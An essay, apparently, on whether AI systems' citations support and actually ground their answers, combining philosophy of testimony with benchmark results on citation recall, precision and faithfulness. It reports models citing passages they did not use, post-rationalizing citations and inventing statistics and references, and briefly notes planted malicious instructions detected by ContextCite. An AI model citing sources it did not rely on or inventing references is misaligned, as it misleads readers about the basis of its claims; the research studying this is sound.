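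An answer can be right by luck even when it cites a source that supports it. Suppose a model consults a five-year-old hospital directory that lists Dr. Lee as head of surgery, then names her and cites the directory. Dr. Lee left the post soon after the directory came out and returned last week. The answer is true, but while she was gone the same procedure would have produced a false one. Checking the citation would not reveal this unless someone also checked whether the directory was current.

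Dr. Lee does run the department, so a reader may fairly ask what is wrong with the answer. Plato raised this question in the *Meno*, where Socrates observes that a traveler with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Linda Zagzebski's modern version compares two equally good cups of espresso, one from a reliable machine and one from an unreliable machine that happened to work. The first machine's reliability does not make its espresso taste better. Similarly, if a reliable source is valuable only because it tends to lead to truth, it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. This is called the swamping problem because the value of being true swamps the value of having been likely to be true.

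Plato answered that knowledge is tied down and so less likely to wander off. A traveler who merely has a true opinion about the road may turn back if the road starts to look wrong, while one who knows the way will carry on. Goldman and Erik Olsson later argued that a reliable process adds value by making further true beliefs more likely, since someone who has used it once can usually use it again. Others think that a true belief reached through skill is an achievement, like a skillful shot in archery, and that achievements are valuable in themselves.

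Goldman and Olsson's reply shows that it is better to own the first machine, but not that the first cup of espresso is better. That leaves part of the philosophical problem unsolved, but it is most of what an overseer needs, because an overseer usually judges a system by its answers in order to decide whether to rely on it again. The swamping argument also assumes that the belief is true. Someone who can't check whether an answer is true can't assume this, and its reliable origin may be the best evidence they have.

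### The teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

The basis of a person's statement can differ from what that person believes. Jennifer Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout creationist who teaches at an elementary school. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favors evolution and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, because her faith outweighs the evidence for her. Lackey holds that the pupils still come to know it.

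If Lackey is right, testimony can give people knowledge that the speaker lacks. The opposing view is that testimony only passes knowledge along, so nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Its defenders can say that Stella is relaying biologists' knowledge to her pupils. But then she is passing on knowledge she doesn't have, which their view was supposed to rule out. They could instead argue that the pupils don't know what Stella taught them, because they would have believed her just as readily if she had taught creationism. That seems too strict, since young children accept most of what their teachers tell them.

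Stella is also a problem for Timothy Williamson's view that one should assert only what one knows. Several ordinary facts support this view. People respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?", and it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." It also seems wrong to tell a friend that her lottery ticket lost when you know only the odds. Thomson makes a similar point about saying "I know." In her example, Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred tells him that he knows Bert will lose and that Bert should throw the tickets away. Bert could complain even if he lost, because he relied on Alfred's word and Alfred had no more evidence than Bert did.

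Thomson thinks that how sure a speaker must be depends on what the listener could lose. Someone who remembers putting cold chicken in the refrigerator that morning can say they know it is there, because a hungry friend who finds it gone has lost very little. If a mistake would be terrible, memory is not a good enough basis for the answer, and the speaker should get up and look.

Lackey thinks that Stella speaks properly, and proposes a norm with two conditions to replace Williamson's. A speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it, and only if she would assert it at least partly because it is reasonable. Stella meets both conditions. A colleague who has read the same textbooks might instead choose each day's lesson by drawing a slip from a box of true and false statements. If he drew the sentence about *Homo erectus* and taught it, he would violate Lackey's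 norm, even though his pupils would hear the same true sentence as Stella's. It would be reasonable for him to believe the sentence, but that wouldn't be why he said it.

The example matters for AI because it shows that a statement's basis can be separate from the speaker's beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which he presumes current AI systems lack. He proposes treating them as if they were human testifiers when that helps answer questions about relying on them. If Stella's pupils can learn from her even though she doesn't believe what she says, a system's lack of beliefs need not by itself prevent people from learning from it.

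People might still need reasons to trust a source that is usually right. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, describes a dispute between reductionists, who think a listener needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, and anti-reductionists, who think having no reason for doubt can be enough. Both sides agree that you may believe a friend with a long record of honesty who says the main road is closed, but they disagree about whether you may believe a new neighbor who says the same. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that on the main theories of testimony, a belief based only on its word is not justified.

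Lackey's second condition is harder to meet than the first for a model that cites its sources. When a model post-rationalizes, the document it cites may make the answer reasonable to believe, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. With respect to that document, the model is like the colleague with the box, who had also read the right textbooks.

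## Do cited sources support what AI systems say?

Testers were checking whether sources support answers long before language models could cite sources. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, ran a test called TREC-9 for programs that answered questions from a large collection of documents. The programs had to return short snippets containing the answer instead of a list of documents (Voorhees, 2000, *Overview of the TREC-9 Question Answering Track*). The best program answered about 65% of the questions.

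Human assessors judged each snippet together with its document. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* lists three judgments: correct, incorrect and not supported. If a program answered "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital but cited a page about Berlin's nightlife, the assessor would mark the answer as not supported. NIST calculated a strict score that treated unsupported answers as wrong and a lenient score that treated them as correct. According to NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, a program earned 1 divided by the rank of its first correct answer. A program that listed the nightlife page first and an encyclopedia entry second would score 1 under the lenient rule and 1/2 under the strict one.

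Strict scoring was an early and limited form of basis scoring. It didn't test whether the document was right, so assessors would have accepted "Bonn" from an old West German handbook. It also didn't test whether the program had used the document, but this hardly mattered when programs copied their snippets from documents instead of writing their own sentences.

### When a source supports a sentence

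The "According to" test that separated the two Berlin documents comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls a sentence "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source for it and an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that the sentence passes the test.

The listener has to interpret the sentence in context. For example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old." In context, this is a claim about Harrison's age in November 1968. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date supports the claim, even if the number 25 appears nowhere in it. Sometimes the listener also needs background knowledge. A page listing running times of 178, 179 and 201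 minutes for three films supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a listener who knows that these films make up the trilogy.

### Citation recall and precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) scored whole answers on citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, excluding sentences that need no citation, such as "Would you like to learn more?" Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to.

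| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 meters tall. | A and B | A gives only the date, B only the height |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930. | C and D | C confirms this, D lists ticket prices |
| Painters give it a new coat about every seven years. | None | |

Pages A and B together support the first sentence, and page C supports the second. The third sentence has no citation, so citation recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. A and B both count toward precision because the first sentence needs both. C also counts, but D does not, so precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

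A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the internet after each sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. It could score well on both by copying sentences from web pages and citing those pages. Liu and colleagues suspected that some early AI search engines did something like this. In early 2023, human raters checked four AI search engines and found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%. The engines with the most precise citations gave the answers that raters found least useful. With only four engines, this pattern could be a coincidence, but copying could also explain it, because copied text is often fully supported by its source but doesn't answer the question.

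### Checking support automatically

Human checking is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used an entailment model, a program that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first establishes the second and 0 otherwise. To measure recall, they join all the passages that a sentence cites and test whether the combined text entails the sentence. To measure precision, they count a citation as irrelevant if the cited passage doesn't entail the sentence on its own and the other cited passages still entail it without that one. Page D is irrelevant because page C is enough without it, while page A counts because removing it leaves only the height.

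The program agreed with human raters about 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision. Some of its errors come from the rules. If page A had given both the date and the height, the program would have called page B irrelevant, although a careful reader might welcome a second source for the height. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this problem and also notes that sources can be too long for the program to process in full. If page C were a long history of Paris that mentioned 1930 near the end, the program might never reach the relevant line. The program also gives no credit for partial support. If page B were about another tower, the first sentence would fail and page A would get no credit, even though it has the right date.

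Many newer tests use a language model as the judge, giving it the sentence, the source and written instructions for scoring. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation counts as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the sentence, so page A would get credit whatever page B contained. The choice of rule can change a score greatly. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one set of answers from GPT-3.5 had a citation precision of 40% under Gao and colleagues' rule and 72% under the paper's own.

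Judges also disagree with people. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared its judge's decisions with human ones on 100 pairs of statements and sources and found a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. It then used the judge for about 80,000 decisions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), people sorted 50 sentences by type of citation error, if any, and the automatic method chose the same label 76% of the time. The people often disagreed with each other too, so the disagreement is partly due to the difficulty of the task.

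A judge that knows what a right answer looks like can fail to check whether its claims have sources. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about climate change and gave the judge a list of points that a good answer to each question should contain. The judge often gave high scores to claims that matched the list but had no source. It treated unsourced claims more strictly when it didn't have the list, so the list had partly returned it to scoring answers by their correctness.

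### How current systems do

The results vary too much for a single figure to describe current systems. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public products. Some were AI search engines and others were "deep research" tools, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. A judge compared each relevant statement with every source the product had listed. In GPT-5's deep research reports, 12.5% of these statements had no support in any listed source. The figure was 54% for Gemini, 75% for YouChat, 90% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity.

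The highest of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and the audit found 58% of the citations accurate, or three or four in a typical report. Yet it found support for only one relevant statement in 40. Both results could be right if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant, such as introductory remarks, but this seems unlikely.

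*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each citation, it checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether the page supported the claim. The last check, which the paper calls factual accuracy, measures support rather than correctness, so a true claim fails if the page doesn't mention it.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
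|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic has little assurance that the page contains the claim, yet this quick check is the one busy readers are most likely to make.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, raising the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models struggle to combine facts accurately from so many sources. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In a long paragraph, several sentences can then be marked as unsupported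 by a citation that was never meant to cover them.

To find where such errors begin, Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source deep research systems on 20 questions. Citation recall was 59% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several programs. One searches the web and summarizes pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. They compared each program's input with its output, which let them trace an unsupported sentence to the step that introduced the error. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors began with the orchestrator.

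The two lowest scores had different causes. About 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were inventions, and the system often cited a page for a precise, made-up statistic that the page didn't contain. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors were inventions. Most of the rest were citation errors, and some citations pointed to the system's own internal notes rather than a web page. Much of MS-Agent's unsupported text may therefore have come from real documents whose citations were lost. Citation recall counts both faults equally, although a reader would much prefer a lost citation to an invention.

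Hirsch and colleagues also tried telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations. On a larger set of 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were between three and four points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance.

Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark of tasks from Perplexity's users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench and got much lower figures, but they used different models and a different checking method. Comparing systems within one benchmark is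 therefore safer than comparing them across several. Newer models released since these tests may do better.

An AI system can cite the right document but still leave the reader to find the passage that supports its claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked two small open models to cite both a document and the exact words in it that support each claim. On biomedical questions, one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passages. On these questions, 82% of citations went to the first two of the five documents supplied, which makes it doubtful that the models chose documents purely for their content.

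### References written from memory

Huebscher and colleagues tested models without web search, which separates knowledge of a subject from the ability to cite sources for it. The questions came from users of a climate chatbot, and climate scientists helped write the grading guides. In knowledge and presentation, the best models matched or exceeded people with PhD-level training. Their answers were also better than those experts had written with help from a weaker model. But the models hallucinated between 10% and 25% of their references, and between 50% and 80% of their image links when the instructions required images.

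These models had to generate every web address from parametric memory. Even if an address was correct and the page supported the claim, the model had not opened the page to write its answer. The test mainly checked whether links led to real pages. Up to half of the sources were inaccessible to the judge, for example because of paywalls, so it often couldn't determine whether they supported the claims. The hallucination rates are therefore a minimum for the share of bad references. But they probably overstate how often systems that can search cite nonexistent pages, since the links in Onweller and colleagues' test nearly always worked.

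### Whether the source is any good

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures. A page claiming that the Eiffel Tower is 500 meters tall fully supports a sentence that repeats the claim. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore rated the sources themselves in *SourceBench*. They put 100 questions to 12 systems, including language models, AI search tools and ordinary Google search, and collected 3,996 web pages. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: relevance, accuracy, objectivity, how current the page was, its author, its owner, its site's reputation and the clarity of its layout.

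GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89 out of 100. The other systems scored between 78 and 83, with Google's top five results at 80. GPT-5's pages were slightly less relevant than Google's, but they were more accurate and came from more authoritative sites. The small differences among the other systems probably mean little. Jin and colleagues calibrated the scoring model on only 45 pages graded by hand, and its scores typically differed from the human ones by about half a point, or almost a full point for how current a page was. One of the researchers is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

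The overall score also mixes reliability with convenience, since a page gains points for having few intrusive ads. Good sources also don't guarantee good answers. GPT-4o's sources ranked fourth overall, but on questions that required combining several facts, it gave the exact answer only 5% of the time, less often than any other system tested on them.

Some tests of automated fact-checking judge a program's evidence by its answer. If the program correctly labels a claim false, its evidence counts as good. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, object that this never examines the evidence. Their method breaks the evidence into separate facts and compares them with the evidence that human annotators collected. But good evidence can differ from what the annotators found. To refute a claim about something Dr. Fauci said, for example, a fact-checker could show that someone else said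 it, or that the statement itself is wrong. Half of the score therefore depends on whether a separate model reaches the right verdict from the program's evidence.

### What a perfect score could miss

An answer can also mislead by omission, which support scores don't penalize. A report could cite good sources for every point against wind power and never mention the evidence in its favor. An audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 leading questions on matters of debate, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5's deep research reports had the best support in the audit, but 55% of its answers to these questions gave only one side.

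A sentence can also be true and well known but have no citation, like the one about painting the Eiffel Tower. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure even for "The Pope is Catholic," because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. That rule is sensible for a product meant to let people check its claims, but it means that low citation recall doesn't show that an answer is unreliable.

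Support scores also can't show whether the model used the source, though they can reveal some citations added after the fact. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as when ChatGPT had passages to read (38% compared with 40%), but citation recall was much lower (27% compared with 74%).

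This gap shrinks or disappears when a suitable document is readily available. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a similar method, which wrote an answer first and then searched for matching evidence in a few documents already known to be relevant. On general-knowledge questions, it scored 94 out of 100 for citing the right documents, higher than any of the methods in which the model wrote its own citations.

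## Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can get a perfect score for support even if the document had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Causation is the hardest of these to check, so researchers change a document, or the activity inside the model, and see whether the answer or the citation changes. McCain's theory of basing applies a similar test to a person's reasons.

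If a model cites a document faithfully, changing the relevant fact in that document should make a difference. Wallat and colleagues add that inserting irrelevant text should not. If the answer stays the same after the insertion, the citation should stay where it was.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the prediction about irrelevant text on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages. The experiment then went as follows:

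1. The model answers the question and attaches citations to particular phrases, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the world's largest penguin.
2. The researchers copy one of these phrases onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in front of it.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

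The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage are not evidence about which penguin is largest, so a model that cites the passage for them is probably just matching words. With random passages, Command R+ cited the passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% with passages that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% with passages that it had cited for something else.

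The researchers got these figures by planting words in passages, so the figures don't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant passage might also have supported the claim before the words were added. The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a control and a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case they asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

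For the control, they ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which it cited the passage anyway:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage, with the words) − P(cites the passage, without them)

The control, which leaves out the planted words, matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages every time, because the researchers had picked them for being cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting, which counts any citation of the passage, therefore doesn't show that the planted words led the model to cite them. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model, which ran without randomness, repeats its original answer. Random passages needed new runs,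 in which the models cited them without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The table gives the results for relevant, uncited passages. The first three sets of questions draw on Wikipedia and RAGTruth on other web pages.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
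| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Other researchers made Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search by training the same Qwen model to search for information, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. None was reliably better than the original model, and R-Search was three percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and turned off searching, so the three search-trained models may cite differently when they choose their own sources.

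Khan and Bhuyan's estimate of one unfaithful citation in seven fits two of the three Wikipedia-based sets, but the test only measures which passage the model cites, so it can't establish where the answer came from. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him both times, in which case its first citation was faithful and only the second was wrong. Or it might have recalled the name from its training. The test does show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, which makes citations weak evidence of where an answer came from.

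Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible explanation, that the model cited the altered passage because it was following instructions. The prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, and that position may have made the model more likely to cite it.

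### Replacing a fact with a false one

Changing a fact in the document is a more direct test of whether the answer came from it. Abbas and colleagues looked for answers containing a date or other number that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. The false number in the new answer suggests that the model used the passages, while the original number suggests that it relied on memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number.

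When researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited those passages. The answer is false, but its citation is faithful. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model correctly answered 1037 but cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

Abbas and colleagues ran this test on 800 questions with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and with Llama-3.1-8B. In the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, 1.2% of answers came from memory, compared with 13.3% in the largest, with 14 billion. Larger models probably have more memorized facts to fall back on. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama had the highest rate, 15.7%, with 8 billion parameters. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory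 carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

The rates depend heavily on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model is right to reject a very implausible date, and it might still have relied on the passage if the date had been correct. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest date changes come closest to testing only where the answer came from.

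About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers gave both dates and included a warning that the source might be wrong. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be a mistake. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%.

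Small editing mistakes can also distort the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles. A model could then read the true year from the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as remembered. Fixing this lowered the measured rate of remembered answers for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

These rates don't correct the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, because they come from a different test. Planting words tests whether a citation will move to a passage that doesn't support the claim, while replacing a fact tests whether the answer depends on the passages at all, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

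### Checking support doesn't reveal use

Replacing facts requires generating every answer twice, so a way to detect answers from memory that takes less computation would be useful. Abbas and colleagues used their results as an answer key to test possible detectors. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

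Four entailment checkers, which are programs that test whether a passage establishes a claim, scored 0.53 on average across six models, about as well as guessing. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so checking for agreement can't detect that the model didn't use the source.

That is a good explanation of why such checks fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit this experiment. The researchers had changed the passages, so every answer from memory contradicted its source. In the Seljuk case, the passages gave 1866 and the answer gave 1037, which a careful reader would notice at once. The checkers missed such contradictions, and for Qwen2.5-7B they rated answers from memory as better supported on average than answers from the passages. A better checker would probably do well on this test, but it wouldn't help with unaltered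 passages, where the answer and the source agree whether or not the model used the source.

### Removing sources

Context attribution methods try to measure influence directly, by removing parts of the text a model has been given and seeing how its answer changes. The best-known comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sentences, and make 32 versions of the text, each keeping a random half or so of the sentences.
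2. For each version, calculate the probability *f* that the model would give its original answer.
3. Find the weights *w* that best predict these probabilities from which sentences each version kept.

The prediction is a simple sum:

log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v* is 1 if a version keeps the sentence and 0 if not, and *b* is a constant. A sentence with a large weight makes the answer much more likely. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, and 32 versions can be enough for a long text. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, only two of the text's 98 sentences mattered much.

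ContextCite can find text that influenced an answer without supporting it, which a support check can't. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, no sentence supports the answer, but ContextCite can still point to the sentence the model misread. It can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it ranked the planted instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time.

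Faizan and Alharthi (2026) use a simpler method in *ProvenAI*. They gave a small model ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two documents. They then removed one document at a time and scored the change on a scale from 0 to 1, basing 80% of the score on the answer's wording and 20% on its citations. By their standard, the model had used only one of the two documents it cited, and seven it hadn't cited had influenced the answer.

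This result covers only one question, and the threshold for influence is weak. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so at least half of the documents will usually count, however little they matter. The average score here was 0.97, so removing almost any document changed nearly everything. Even the cited document that counted as weak can't have scored much below 0.7. Faizan and Alharthi also ran their system on 7,405 questions, but they turned off the removal test because it would have taken about ten times as much computing.

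Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same answers. The table gives average scores over the six models.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| How much they change its probabilities over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| The effect of removing a passage or keeping only that passage | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
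| Whether a passage supports the claim, or whether the model's probabilities favor memory or evidence | 2 | 0.46 and 0.51 |

They also ran ContextCite on one model, where it scored 0.51, so a low ContextCite score is poor evidence that an answer came from memory. This doesn't make it a bad method, since its inventors designed it to find influential sentences rather than to identify answers from memory.

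The best methods run the model with and without the passages and compare its confidence in the disputed number. If the model was already confident of 1037 without the passages, they add little to that confidence, and the answer is more likely to have come from memory. The detector has to be given the number to check. When Abbas and colleagues made it search the whole answer for suspicious numbers instead, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

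### When a warning is worth giving

A detector could warn readers that an answer probably came from memory and not from the source it cites. Some warnings would be wrong and would cast doubt on good citations. Suppose that missing an answer from memory is *c* times as bad as giving a false warning. If a fraction *p* of the warnings are right, each warning gains *pc* − (1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only if

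*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If doubting a good citation is as bad as missing an answer from memory, warnings help only when more than half of them are right. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, no model did better than 45%. At that rate, a hundred warnings would catch 45 answers from memory and cast doubt on 55 good citations, which is worse than giving no warnings. The main problem is that answers from memory are rare. When there are ten or more good citations for every bad one, even a detector that ranks answers fairly well will mostly flag good ones.

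The result changes if a missed answer from memory is worse than a false warning, as it may well be when a false warning only makes the reader spend a minute opening a document. If a missed answer is three times as bad, only a quarter of the warnings need to be right. The same hundred warnings would then gain 135 and lose 55. With that ratio, Abbas and colleagues found that warnings could reduce the weighted total of both errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model, by 7% or less for two of the other five models, and not at all for the remaining three.

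### What the model knew and what it used

Most of these difficulties arise when a model has both memorized a fact and read it in the document. Its answer is then overdetermined, like the doctor's diagnosis from two tests, and can stay the same when the document is removed, even if the model used it. McCain's solution is to set the other reasons aside, but there is no simple way to switch off a model's memory of one fact while it answers a question.

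Replacing the fact avoids this problem by making the document and the model's memory disagree, but it shows only which one the model follows when they do. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, and it followed the altered passage for 191 of these. We can't conclude that, when the passages were unaltered, it took its answers to those 191 from them. Similarly, a doctor who trusts a scan over a blood test when they conflict may, when they agree, have decided from the blood test before the scan arrived.

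The detectors have the same limitation. The best signal scored 0.81 on claims that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't have made without the passages, but only 0.65 on claims it could have made without them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector measures what the model had already learned instead of what it used, and that separating the two is an open problem.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what three open models knew by training them on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions, supplying three passages from that collection and three from documents outside it. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to sort the passages into those the model had already learned and those that were new to it. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Trinh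 and colleagues point out that all four methods rely on removing text, which doesn't remove what the model has learned. But even sorting the passages perfectly by whether the model had been trained on them would not show which ones it used, because a model can still read a passage it has seen before.

Even when the model isn't answering from memory, the same problem arises if several documents contain the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested this on long documents with text and charts. For 41% to 56% of the items in one test, hiding one copy of the fact made it look unnecessary, but hiding every copy changed the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to have trouble here too, because adding up weights can't represent a case where either of two sentences is enough.

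Some methods avoid this problem by measuring something else. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a program that learns from removal tests and finds the passages that people marked as evidence, even when the model didn't need the document to answer correctly. This helps readers check the answer, but in those cases it doesn't show that the model used the passages.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might show what it used to answer a question, even if its answers can't. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe, a small program trained to recognize patterns in that activity. When memory and the supplied text were each enough to answer the question, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the text. But its performance dropped when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, so it may be responding partly to matching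 words, much as the models do when they cite.

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They ran the model twice on each question. For example, when the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the other included an irrelevant sentence of the same form. After the answer, the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a period. They copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the bracket over the period. A score of 1 means copying the activity from the relevant run fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

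The word "Uganda" in the question was one place where the model's activity affected the citation. The question is identical in both runs, so activity there can differ only because of the preceding document. Copying this activity from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss think the model marks the name as already seen in the document, and that later components use this mark to determine whether the model cites. Many components contribute. Disrupting one in the middle of the network removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but restoring any single one typically recovered only 10% to 30% of it.

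Van Dort and Heuss also found that they could change how often the model cited without much effect on its answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed how often the answers were correct. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. The model's activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there, one would expect that activity to matter a great deal. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may use separate, parallel processes to produce the answer and to determine whether to cite.

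This is the best explanation so far of how post-rationalization could happen, but the study didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so we don't know how much answering and citing overlap. The choice of irrelevant documents may also have made matching names look more important than it is. If those documents were about other countries, the model could rule them out just by checking for "Uganda". A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would be a harder test. If the model cited it for the capital, that would be strong evidence that it was matching names and ignoring the document's content.

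### Larger models and longer arguments

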